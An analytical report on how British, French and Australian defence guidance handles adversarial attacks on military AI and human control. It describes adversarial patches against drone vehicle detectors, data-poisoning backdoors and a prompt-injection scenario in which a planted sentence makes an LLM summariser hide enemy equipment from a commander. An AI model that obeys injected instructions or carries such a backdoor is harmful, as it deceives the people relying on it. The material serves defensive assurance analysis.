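# Adversarial manipulation and human control in British, French and Australian guidance on military AI

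## Attacks on military AI and the documents compared

Adversarial manipulation is an opponent's attempt to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system give a wrong or useless output. In war, a unit might cover its vehicles with a printed pattern, or an intelligence service might corrupt the pictures used to train an image-recognition system. Such failures differ from ordinary faults because the opponent chooses when and where they happen.

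Defence bodies in Britain, France and Australia have published guidance relevant to attacks on military AI. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) issued a Defence AI Strategy in 2022 and followed it with a directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). France's defence ethics committee has given the armed forces minister several opinions, including one in 2021 on autonomy in lethal weapons. Australia's defence science agency published a technical report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, in 2021. If a test team finds a way to fool a system, someone has to be told, someone has to decide whether the system may still go into service, and the finding may change how closely people must control it.

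### Types of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of these attacks, classifies them by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines seven classes of attack, including poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and attacks on hardware, and maps them to eight attacker goals, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also defines the field broadly, including weaknesses in workflows and supply chains as well as in software.

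An evasion attack alters what a model senses in use, without changing the model itself. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a risk guideline from a working group, describes a small change that looks normal to a person but causes the AI to misclassify. Physical attacks are often easier for people to notice. Detection software may miss an army lorry with a garish printed sheet on its roof, but the sheet is obvious to anyone who looks at the drone's picture. To address this drawback, *VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for making wearable camouflage that hides soldiers from automatic detection by drones and also blends into the terrain.

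Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. An opponent might post doctored photographs of its tanks on websites where a contractor gathers training images, with a small mark painted on each tank and a caption calling it a lorry. The trained recogniser identifies ordinary tanks correctly and passes its tests, but reports a lorry whenever the mark appears. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The NIST taxonomy distinguishes backdoors from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on a few chosen inputs, and availability poisoning, which degrades the whole model. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the taxonomy, said in NIST's announcement of an earlier edition that controlling a few dozen training samples can be enough to poison a model.

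Decoys and false sensor signals change what an AI system's sensors detect, so they can deceive a system that is working as its designers intended. An inflatable tank with a heater inside looks like a real tank to a thermal camera, and a forged satellite-navigation signal can make a drone miscalculate its position by kilometres. These tricks are marginal in the technical literature because they are older than machine learning and also fool people. Vassilev and colleagues confine their field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. The European Defence Agency guideline lists evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, in which an opponent queries a model to learn about its workings or its training data. A test plan based on either document could easily omit decoys and false signals.

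Hidden instructions threaten systems built on large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. A headquarters might use one to summarise captured papers and foreign news for a commander. If the opponent plants a page containing a sentence that tells the model to leave out bridging equipment, the commander may receive a fluent summary with no sign of the coming river crossing. This attack is called prompt injection, or indirect prompt injection when the instruction arrives in material that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the NCSC in December 2025, David C explained that the weakness lies in the design. Developers put their own instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt, and current models enforce no security boundary between the two. The NCSC considers prompt injection potentially harder to counter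 than SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database through an input field, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reported that the NCSC sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be eliminated.

Defences exist against most of these attacks. Engineers can clean training data, add manipulated examples to it so that the model learns to withstand them, or add random noise to inputs so that an attacker finds it harder to tune a pattern. The European Defence Agency's assessment is that each defence works against only some classes of attack, and that some defences make the model worse at its normal job. Some risk therefore remains, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to say how much is tolerable because that depends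 on the use. A person with authority has to accept the remaining risk, reduce it further or refuse it, and national guidance has to assign that decision to someone.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers usually test a recogniser on images that they kept out of its training and report the share it gets right. That figure predicts performance when future images resemble the test images and nobody is choosing them. An opponent does choose. Let *f* be the recogniser, *x* an image with correct answer *y*, *D* the range of images from which the testers draw, and *A* the set of changes an opponent can make to a scene, including no change at all. The two measures are then:

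$$\text{ordinary accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)=y\,]$$

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(a(x))=y \ \text{ for every } a \in A\,]$$

Accuracy under attack can never exceed ordinary accuracy, but ordinary accuracy sets no lower limit on it. A recogniser that is 98 per cent accurate in ordinary conditions may be 90 per cent accurate under attack, or zero. To measure accuracy under attack, testers must search for the most damaging change, as an opponent would.

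An attack's success can depend heavily on how narrowly it is tailored. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) attacked a segmentation model, which decides for every pixel whether it belongs to a vehicle. Before the attack, the model located the vehicle in all 24 simulated overhead images. One printable patch, designed to work on any vehicle, made it fail on ten of them. Patches computed separately for each image made it fail on all 24. The researchers treat the last result as an upper bound, since a real attacker would need to know the exact picture in advance.

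Averages also hide the conditions that favour an attacker. Over the whole test set, the universal patch stopped the same model from detecting about 13 per cent of the vehicles it would otherwise have found. When the camera was almost directly overhead, Shrestha and colleagues measured a success rate of 69 per cent at heights of 19 to 30 metres and under 4 per cent above 50 metres, so the average understates the risk to drones that fly low.

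### A measured attack on vehicle detection

Most published attacks exist only as edited images. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, also printed their adversarial patches and put them on real cars. They attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 object detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Their software adjusted a pattern step by step to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object. The software penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They tried the patterns on the car's roof and on strips laid on the ground around it.

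In edited images, the detector scored 56.22 per cent on mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding the vehicles and penalises false alarms. A random pattern on the roof cut the score to 20.01 per cent, and the optimised pattern cut it to 5.98 per cent. Simply covering the roof with something of that size therefore accounted for about 36 of the roughly 50 points lost. The effect of the optimised design is clearer in the objectness scores, which it reduced by 73 per cent on average, compared with 29 per cent for the random pattern.

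For the physical trial, Woo and Lee printed the roof patch at about 119 by 84 centimetres and filmed 7,351 frames of three cars, from a height of about 40 metres beside a street and from a drone at about 60 metres over a car park. Beside the street, the detector's average confidence in cars with a roof patch fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of its level for cars without one. Over the car park, it fell to between 21 and 75 per cent. In the edited images, the ground strips had reduced confidence the most, but outdoors they did worse than the roof patches, probably because their pattern has to line up with the car, and small errors in placement or viewpoint spoil it.

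This is good evidence that a printed sheet can weaken a detector outdoors, but weaker evidence about how many vehicles a modern military system would miss. The outdoor figures measure the detector's confidence rather than the number of cars it missed. The comparison was with bare cars rather than cars under a random sheet, and the test used only one detector, of an old design.

Shrestha and colleagues obtained a much less alarming result. They tested four detectors and compared each attack with a plain decal of the same size. The optimised pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the failure rate. They then photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, and none of the 21 trials within the range of simulated heights succeeded. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent. Their patch was also more tightly constrained, because it had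 to use colours they had measured from a real printer and stay close to an existing design. The two studies differ in detector, pattern and setting, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that a general statement about "vulnerability to patches" is of little use to someone deciding on a particular system. That person needs results for that system, at the heights where it will fly, against an opponent with a stated amount of knowledge.

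### Reliability, robustness, security and resilience

Guidance on military AI calls for all four of these qualities, often together, but a system can have one without the others. Reliability is the narrowest. The European Defence Agency defines it as the capacity to perform specific tasks accurately and predictably under a given set of conditions. For example, a detector that finds nearly every vehicle in clear summer weather is reliable under those conditions.

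Robustness concerns what happens outside those conditions, but definitions of it differ. The European Defence Agency defines it as maintaining expected performance under a wide variety of conditions, including ones that differ from those of training. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the ability to withstand attacks on security and privacy, and they exclude ordinary inaccuracy from their subject. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test of a military vehicle recogniser on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting and multi-spectral camouflage. Netting is a hostile measure in the everyday sense, but it was not designed to exploit a particular model. A supplier could therefore honestly call a recogniser robust after such a test without having tested it against an optimised patch. Natural conditions can also greatly reduce performance.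 Simulated snow, rain, fog and similar effects lowered the score of Woo and Lee's detector from 56 to 34 per cent without a patch.

Security means protecting the system, its data and its model against hostile access, tampering and deception. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, after something has gone wrong. If a drone crew notices contradictory detections, switches the recogniser off and carries on by eye, the system is resilient even if the recogniser is faulty. Engineers call such a fallback a degraded mode.

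Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system for a given use. It must cover hostile action as well as bad weather. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* says that designers who do not understand and mitigate the weaknesses of machine learning cannot assure users that a system is safe and secure. Defence practice still lags behind. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, notes that civilian development never accounted for contested conditions and asks for a baseline of adversarial testing in 2026 and 2027.

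### Forms of human control

People can control a weapon or a decision aid in three ways, which armed forces often combine. A person can approve each action before it happens (a human "in the loop"), or watch the system act on its own and be able to stop it (a human "on the loop"). Commanders can also set limits beforehand, such as an area, a period of time or a class of target, and let the system act within them without further consent. According to UK MoD guidance, higher levels of autonomy typically leave less room for human decisions.

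Manipulation affects each form of human control differently. Approval works best against false alarms. If a decoy produces a request to strike, the operator can refuse or look for a second source. Approval does not help when a patch hides a vehicle from the recogniser, because no request appears. A supervisor needs a visible sign of trouble and enough time to act on it. Limits set in advance still hold when the recogniser is wrong, unless they depend on the same corrupted input. A boundary on the map offers little protection once a forged navigation signal has made the drone miscalculate its position. Adding human control after a bad test result therefore helps only if it gives people information or a power that the attack has not compromised.

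### The documents

The texts under comparison come from different kinds of author and carry very different authority.

| Document | Author | Date | Force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence AI Strategy | UK Ministry of Defence | 2022 | Policy; sets direction for the department | How the MoD will adopt and use AI |
| JSP 936, Part 1 | UK MoD | November 2024 | Directive; MoD staff must apply it | AI developed or bought for defence needs, from early research to disposal |
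| Opinion on autonomy in lethal weapon systems, with later opinions on digital equipment and AI | French defence ethics committee | 2021 onwards | Advice to the minister | Ethical questions raised by particular technologies |
| *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* | Defence Science and Technology Group, Australia | 2021 | Technical report; no binding force | Record of an expert workshop, with proposed methods for assessing ethical risk |

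JSP 936 covers much more than weapons. The UK MoD's examples include software that recognises objects in surveillance imagery, tools that propose courses of action to commanders, and language models used in personnel work. The directive excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and common office tools when their output carries little risk. It separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, calls for older AI to comply as far as possible, and lets projects tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the added risk.

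The French committee has no such authority over the armed forces. Its opinions influence them through the minister who receives them, and the 2021 opinion is based on a distinction between fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France has renounced, and weapons with autonomous functions that stay under human command. The Australian report requires even less of its readers. It summarises discussions at a 2019 workshop, arranges the questions under five "facets" of ethical AI, and offers project teams optional tools. A demanding statement in the report therefore has less immediate effect than a mild requirement in JSP 936, although it may describe the better practice.

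## What the UK requires against adversaries

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) forecasts that adversaries will attack British AI systems by information, cyber and physical means. Its examples are poisoned data, corrupted hardware components in the supply chain, and interference with communications and commands. The MoD expected opponents to try both to impair the systems and to undermine confidence in them. Undermining confidence may require little technical success, because crews who hear that a recognition system once missed a column of tanks may switch it off even when it would have worked.

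The MoD promised to harden its AI against manipulation, guard against deception and develop "reversionary modes", which correspond to degraded modes. It also promised protocols to protect the integrity of its data, including data from outside sources. It planned a "joint warfare centre" for these problems, which would start as a virtual network around the Defence AI Centre, the department's technical hub, and the Joint Force Cyber Group. The MoD warned suppliers that test processes might need to consider adversarial interference, and told them to disclose their products' limitations. A later chapter describes how unexpected behaviour by AI-enabled forces, whether intentional or caused by manipulation, could be misunderstood and lead to uncontrolled escalation.

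These commitments do not require individual projects to take specific actions. The UK Ministry of Defence set such requirements two years later in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive also known as JSP 936, which it calls its principal policy framework for AI. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action, and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. The cover note softens both by describing the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

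### Definitions and the operating domain

One of the UK Ministry of Defence (MoD)'s five ethical principles for AI is that systems must be "reliable, robust and secure". Paragraph 73 of JSP 936 defines the three words. A reliable system behaves as intended within acceptable performance criteria, even if nobody can predict each output. A robust system responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design, although the MoD concedes that a team is unlikely to identify all such inputs. Security covers accidental data loss, protection against adversarial action, and the effects of connecting the AI to other systems. The MoD adds resilience, the ability to manage and recover from failure, which the original principle left out.

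Hostile inputs therefore belong under "secure". The NIST taxonomy uses "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand attack, so a contract that requires only a "robust" system could mean different things to an American supplier and a British buyer.

The question of adversaries comes up early for a project that buys a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle. Under paragraph 36, the team must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the maker designed the product for and those in which the forces will use it. The team must also test the AI to understand any loss of performance, and should take particular note of the greater potential for malign action by an adversary. Trials in mud and smoke are therefore compulsory for a delivery robot that is to carry ammunition, while the weaker "should" applies to considering whether someone might try to mislead it.

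Paragraph 36 applies to physical machines. Buyers of a digital system, such as image-analysis software or a language model for a headquarters, should identify its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to work. They have no matching duty to test the difference between civilian and military use, but the general rules still apply to them. Paragraph 75 requires every team to define the operating context and communicate it to risk owners and operators.

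The same paragraph requires teams to limit what a system can do, so that they can quantify the risk better. These limits may be on place, time or function. A drone that can search only one valley for 20 minutes, and cannot release a weapon, can do only limited harm whatever its recogniser outputs. Such limits help against unforeseen attacks. However, the MoD does not require them to work independently of inputs that an opponent might corrupt, such as satellite navigation.

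### Threat analysis and reports to the risk owner

Paragraph 79 requires projects to analyse reasonable security threats and vulnerabilities in the intended operating context. The analysis should include the development environment, supply chains and data chains. Under paragraph 197, security analyses must cover both conventional risks and an adversary's interference with the AI's performance, for example through a misleading input that induces an incorrect output. This wording is broad enough to include prompt injection, although the directive does not name it.

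"Reasonable" leaves the team to decide how capable an opponent to assume. Woo and Lee gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector, which may be more than a real opponent would have. The UK Ministry of Defence disclosed in its strategy that developers of Project SPOTTER, which finds objects in satellite images, had explored open-source frameworks including YOLO, the family that Woo and Lee attacked. An opponent can download such a framework and practise on it, but without the classified images used to develop the British model. Competent teams could therefore disagree about whether a well-informed attacker is a reasonable threat to assume.

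Under paragraph 80, teams must put guards and mitigations in place that give an appropriate level of confidence in security throughout development and use. These should address every threat identified in the analysis. Under paragraph 81, designers should also minimise, as far as is reasonably practicable, the "adversarial attack surface", meaning the points at which an opponent can reach or influence the system. For example, if an image recogniser accepts pictures from the public as well as from army drones, closing the public channel removes one such point.

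Some weaknesses will remain after this work, and staff must report all known ones to the risk owner for action. For example, a test team that finds an effective camouflage pattern it cannot counter must report it. Under paragraph 165, developers must supply relevant information with any model built for real use, and this should include its known errors and weaknesses. Under paragraph 166, a risk owner who wants to reuse a model must first confirm appropriate access to relevant information about it, which should also include those flaws. The directive has no reporting line to the joint warfare centre planned in 2022. Each main part of the department has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that that part's governance captures risks arising from other AI projects.

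This reporting duty covers only "known" vulnerabilities, so a team that barely searches for attacks will have few to report, and its short list may make the system look secure. Paragraph 6 offers some protection by obliging risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout the system's life. To judge this well, they need to ask which attacks the team tried, how much it assumed the opponent knew, and how long it searched, because JSP 936 does not oblige the team to provide those details unless asked.

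### Training data

The rules on data are among the firmest in the directive. Paragraph 196 gives data poisoning as an example of a security risk that teams must analyse from the earliest practicable opportunity, and paragraph 197 extends security analysis to the data used in development. Staff must assure and record the provenance of data from collection until the AI ingests it. Paragraph 202 repeats this duty for all training and test data, including data the MoD supplies. One stated purpose is to exclude vulnerabilities that an adversary has introduced.

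These records matter because ordinary testing is a poor defence against a careful poisoner. In the earlier example, a contractor unknowingly gathered pictures of marked tanks captioned as lorries. If the contractor splits that collection into training and verification sets, some doctored pictures will end up in the verification set with their false captions. When the model labels a marked tank as a lorry, its answer will match the caption and be counted as correct. A verification set from another source would have correct captions, but it would probably contain no marked tanks, so the test would not reveal the fault. Under JSP 936, teams must keep the two sets separate and, where possible, should collect verification data separately. Both rules improve the test, but they don't guarantee that it will expose a backdoor.

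A record of origin would show that the photographs came from an unverified website but not that someone had altered them, so "assured" must mean more than "recorded". The UK Ministry of Defence does not prescribe a method for checking.

Commercial models make the rule harder to meet. The MoD acknowledges that most developers use ready-made software, libraries and data, which are hard to assure to the standard of bespoke software. MoD teams must therefore require suppliers to argue convincingly that such components have not undermined confidence in the AI. A company that trained a language model on much of the public web can hardly vouch for all of that data. Projects that still want to use the model can tailor the requirement, and they are likely to do so most often where the MoD has least control over the training data.

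### Testing inside and outside the domain

Once a team has a working model, paragraph 170 requires the team to demonstrate it across the whole ODD, including boundary conditions and realistic edge cases. Paragraph 171 requires the team to show that the model behaves safely when inputs fall outside the ODD. Teams should also give evidence that their testing was sufficient, such as measures of how much of the ODD it covered.

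Good coverage is weak evidence against someone who is looking for the gaps. Suppose that a recogniser fails on one in every 10,000 scenes in its ODD, and that testers try 1,000 scenes at random. The chance that they see the fault at least once is:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

Nine times out of ten they would report a clean result. That report would be fair for peacetime use, since crews would seldom meet the fault either. But an opponent who found the fault could reproduce the scene that triggers it on every vehicle. According to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on software-defined defence, an adversary can probe for exactly the input conditions that testing missed, so a case for certification that relies only on best-case testing will fail if an adversary is present.

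It is also unclear which of the two testing paragraphs applies to a camouflage pattern. If the team defined the ODD by height, weather and terrain, a car under a printed sheet, in clear weather and 60 metres below a drone, could be inside it. The rule about inputs outside the ODD would then not apply, and the testers would have to decide whether the sheet is a "realistic edge case". The team can remove this doubt, which could otherwise last through testing, by addressing hostile measures when it writes the ODD. If the ODD requires the recogniser to work against printed patterns up to a certain size, the testers have to demonstrate that it does. If the ODD excludes such patterns, they have to show that the system behaves safely when it encounters one.

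Once a system is in service, staff must monitor its environment, to check that it is still within its ODD, and its performance, at an appropriate rate. When the AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject expert should make additional checks on its output. Monitoring performance in war is difficult because staff are not given the correct answers afterwards, and the log does not record the vehicles a system missed. The system's own confidence scores may not help. Woo and Lee's patches lowered the detector's confidence that any object was present, so a covered car could produce the same low score as empty tarmac.

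The MoD requires a "Secure by Design" approach throughout a system's life, including after delivery. It warns in paragraph 195 that traditional management of security risk may not be satisfactory for AI, and adds that a system may need to defend and monitor itself with minimal manual interference. This needs care in a weapon, where a false alarm in the self-defence software could disable a function that the crew needs.

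### Failing safe and failing operational

Paragraph 209 gives the most direct instruction about behaviour under attack. Assurance must cover the system's behaviour wherever it can reasonably be expected to leave its ODD, which in many defence uses may happen because of adversarial action. In such cases, teams must carefully consider how the system fails, including options such as "fail safe" and "fail operational".

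The directive does not define either term. In ordinary engineering use, a system that fails safe moves to the state that does the least harm, as when a drone stops its attack and returns to base. A system that fails operational keeps performing its function, perhaps less well, because stopping would be worse. A warship's missile defence would probably be designed to fail operational, because if it shuts down whenever its sensor data look suspicious, the next missile may hit the ship.

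An opponent makes it harder to decide whether a system should enter a safe state or carry on. Engineers dealing with accidental faults can rely on the safe state, but an enemy may want to trigger it. If the enemy can easily forge a signal that sends every drone home, it can clear the sky without shooting any down. If the drones carry on regardless, the enemy can try to steer them towards the wrong target. The better option depends on whether a missing system or a deceived one would do more harm in that mission, and it may differ between functions of the same machine. For example, a drone could lock its weapon but keep flying and sending pictures.

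Either option works only if something detects the failure. It is easy to notice a forged position that jumps several kilometres in a second, but not a vehicle that the recogniser never reports. The directive does not require anyone to show that the fallback's trigger works against an opponent who is trying not to set it off.

Guidance outside the directive indicates how a system might respond. AI Knowledge Tree's *Measuring Robustness*, a training card made in collaboration with the MoD's science laboratory, suggests that a system facing adversarial interference could switch to a predefined safe mode or refer to a human operator. Referral fails if the enemy is jamming the radio link. For periods without human control, *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* recommends that engineers specify fallback behaviour beforehand, that this behaviour be cautious by default,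 and that control return to the operator as soon as connectivity or confidence is restored.

### Whether "robust" and "secure" split the evidence

The definitions could divide the work between verification engineers, who would test unfamiliar inputs under the heading of robustness, and security specialists, who would study adversaries. For example, the engineers might photograph lorries under tarpaulins, mud and snow, while the specialists examine the supply chain, the network and access to the model. Both groups could do this work well without anyone flying a drone over a lorry that carries an optimised pattern.

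JSP 936 does not require this division. Many of its duties name no one to carry them out, and the Responsible AI Senior Officer must allocate roles to suit the organisation. But teams must combine its security rules with a separate internal security policy, while safety has its own publications and standards. Existing departments and contracts are therefore likely to keep security and safety evidence apart, although several paragraphs of JSP 936 partly bring them together.

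| Paragraph | Duty | Force | Place of hostile action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Define and demonstrate a response to expected inputs outside the design | Must | Not mentioned |
| 141 | Analyse hazards that the AI introduces | Must | A footnote includes security hazards |
| 171 | Demonstrate safe behaviour outside the ODD | Must | Not mentioned |
| 193 | Include adversarial environments and excursions beyond the ODD in risk analysis | Should | Named |
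| 196 | Include AI security risks in wider safety cases | Must | Data poisoning is the example |
| 197 | Analyse adversaries' interference with performance | Must | Named |
| 209 | Assure behaviour in expected excursions from the ODD | Must | Named as a possible cause |

Paragraph 193 is of limited help because it only recommends, as good practice, that safety analysts consider how other parties might behave in both benign and adversarial environments. Paragraph 209 is compulsory and makes adversarial action a matter for assurance as a whole. However, it concerns departures from the ODD, and the car under the printed sheet may never have left the ODD.

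Paragraphs 141 and 196 link security to safety most firmly. A hazard analysis must include security hazards, and any new hazard must be passed to the safety process for the whole system. Risks such as poisoning must also appear in the wider safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. A safety manager therefore cannot properly sign off a recogniser while leaving its vulnerability to adversarial patches to the security department.

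So the directive brings the two groups' evidence back together in the documentation, but it does not require them to run a joint experiment. The security specialists could write that a printed pattern might hide a lorry, the verification engineers could report good results on lorries without the pattern, and both documents could go into the same safety case. To learn how often the pattern works, the project has to turn the threat the specialists described into a test for the engineers to run. The UK Ministry of Defence leaves that step to local management.

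The training card, AI Knowledge Tree, links robustness closely to the ability to withstand adversarial inputs, and advises developers to test against data manipulation, spoofing and conflicting signals. This use of the term is closer to NIST's than to paragraph 73's. The card is meant to prompt discussion and does not replace the processes in JSP 936, so a supplier could follow the directive's narrower definition without breaking any rule.

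*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, organises the material differently. It starts with explicit "assurance claims" and collects all relevant evidence around them, from the provenance of training data to cybersecurity test reports. A claim might be that a recogniser finds lorries even when an enemy tries to hide them. Test results from clean photographs alone would clearly not be enough to support that claim, whichever department produced them.

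### Missing tests and pass marks

JSP 936 Part 1 names no specific adversarial test. It does not state how strong an attack a system must withstand, how much testers should assume the opponent knows, or what failure rate is acceptable. Nor does it expressly require a red team, a group that plays the enemy and attacks the system. One project team could spend months optimising patterns to fool its recogniser while another discussed the danger at a meeting and recorded some mitigations, and both might argue that they had analysed the reasonable threats.

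Projects must set their own performance targets for the operating context and show that they meet them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. AI Knowledge Tree's *Measuring Reliability* similarly advises teams to choose thresholds that balance operational needs against the possible consequences of failure. Neither requires a separate target for performance under attack.

Where AI replaces people or older technology, the MoD allows teams to compare it with what it replaces. Paragraph 77 suggests that a "Globally At Least Equivalent" target may be appropriate. If a team reads "globally" as overall performance, an image-recognition system could meet this target by beating human analysts on ordinary images, even if it fails against a pattern that would fool none of them. Paragraph 207 creates a similar difficulty by accepting that some systems can tolerate individual wrong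 outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable. This is sensible when errors are scattered, but an opponent can concentrate them on an important target, such as a particular convoy.

In paragraph 206, the MoD explains why it gives so little detail. It says the range of technologies and development methods makes it "neither possible nor appropriate" to prescribe how teams should resolve the differences between assuring traditional software and assuring AI. Those differences include imprecise requirements, excessive complexity and behaviour that adapts or that nobody can predict in detail. The MoD calls the resulting uncertainty "assurance risk" and says teams must not adopt AI where that risk is too great.

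The argument is persuasive against a single compulsory test. Testing with a printed patch is irrelevant to logistics-planning software, and a fixed list of attacks would soon be out of date. Methods for generating suitable tests are also immature. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes how the automated-driving industry derives test scenarios from a declared ODD, but leaves automatically deriving adversarial scenarios for military command to future work. None of this is a reason to excuse projects from stating the attacker they assumed, the attacks they tried and the result. That requirement would suit almost any technology and would help the risk owner compare systems.

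Documents other than Part 1 may give more detail. Under paragraph 25, organisations must review the latest government and commercial standards and consider applying even optional ones, so a project can take its list of attacks from NIST or the NCSC. The MoD has also issued internal assurance questions, and its Part 2 risk toolkit is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*. Suppliers without access to that material cannot tell from Part 1 how much evidence will satisfy a buyer. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish minimum assurance thresholds for each of the directive's five risk levels, and that its pilot test facility, the AI Model Arena, become permanent.

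## How the UK sets human control and approval

A risk owner who learns that an opponent can fool a system might put people in closer control of it. British policy on the degree of control dates from *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence (MoD) statement that accompanied the Defence AI Strategy. The MoD did not rule out AI in weapons, but it required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People may control such a weapon by supervising it in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. The MoD considers the degree of autonomy and the type of control case by case.

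An annex on lethal autonomous weapons states that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The MoD also opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle.

The 2022 paper comes closest to tying control to risk in its principle of responsibility. Under this principle, duty holders, the people answerable for the safety of an activity, should not accept responsibility for an AI system unless they are satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks". An officer who knew of an effective attack on a system could cite this clause to decline responsibility for it. But the clause gives no scale, so each duty holder has to judge how much control the risks require.

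### Control, involvement and accountability

In the cover note to JSP 936, its 2024 directive, the UK Ministry of Defence bases its policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate involvement. Involvement is whatever people do to achieve that control. For an armed drone, it could include an engineer's decision to keep the weapon locked outside a marked area, as well as an operator's approval of each strike. Footnote 7 of the directive applies the policy to autonomous systems throughout their life cycle.

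Paragraph 58 requires every project to set out where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible for the system's use in each context the MoD has agreed. Projects must also assess the system's effects on people at every level of autonomy it offers. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a web summary of a House of Lords inquiry, reproduces the MoD's five-level scale, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". JSP 936 does not set a minimum form of supervision for any level. A team could place its system correctly on the scale without establishing how long the operator has to object.

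The MoD explains this reluctance to set fixed requirements in the cover note. It judges compliance by how a system does something, so it keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a team can modify a system, or the arrangements around it, until people have meaningful control. On this view, vulnerability to printed patterns does not disqualify a recogniser. The team could add a different sensor, confine the system to a safer task or have an analyst check its reports.

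The formula also links control to accountability, which the cover note treats as a consequence of control. Military Ethics' *The UK's AI Principles*, a teaching page on the 2022 principles, similarly explains responsibility in terms of defined lines of control, accountability and risk ownership. An attack can leave an officer formally accountable for a strike but without real control over it, because the officer sees only a display that the enemy has corrupted. Showing that the officer could notice the manipulation and act in time requires a test.

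### Real-time supervision of fast defences

In 2022 the Ministry of Defence wrote that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous human control" without always supervising a system as it acts, and that requiring supervision might needlessly limit its performance. It gave the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship's defences may have to detect the threat and open fire faster than a person could react.

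A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 1.7 kilometres a second. If a ship's radar detects it 30 kilometres away, it reaches the ship in under 18 seconds, and an interceptor needs part of that time to reach the missile. An officer who had to study the radar picture before approving the interception could easily use up the rest. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, reported that automatic air defences had been in use for more than 20 years and cited an estimate that 89 countries have them. Britain operates one called Phalanx.

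Commanders control such a defence mainly through decisions they take before the attack. They might allow automatic fire only in one sector, at objects above a certain speed, and while they expect an attack. These limits also protect against crude deception, because a false radar track that moves like an airliner would not meet the conditions for firing. An enemy who knew the conditions could forge a track that met them, and nobody would have time to question it. The need for speed in the MoD's example is a good argument against requiring human approval of every shot, but the example doesn't address deception.

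### The Lords committee and the government's reply

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee chaired by Lord Lisvane published 36 conclusions and recommendations on AI in weapon systems in its report *Proceed with Caution*. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee wanted the government to put "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice.

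The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) reports that the committee found context-appropriate control difficult to define. In the committee's view, whether control is sufficient depends on factors such as the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and where and for how long forces deploy the system. The committee asked the government to show that its AI-enabled autonomous weapons would operate under enough human control to comply with international humanitarian law.

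The committee also asked the government to adopt definitions. Under its proposal, a weapon would be "fully" autonomous if, once switched on, it could find, select and lethally attack targets without further input from its operator. The government refused because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It also objected that the proposed wording described what a system could do and ignored the controls that people apply to it.

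The second objection has some merit, because a ship's gun with an automatic mode might count as fully autonomous even if the crew never switched that mode on. But the refusal makes it harder to check the MoD's assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons. The 2022 annex contrasts unacceptable weapons with those with context-appropriate human involvement, and the MoD itself judges what is appropriate.

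The committee concluded that the government was not doing enough to protect British systems from hostile interference. The Ministry of Defence replied that it was doing significant work with other departments and allies to understand threats and make its systems resilient. The reply gives no test or deadline and does not explain how a weakness would affect human control.
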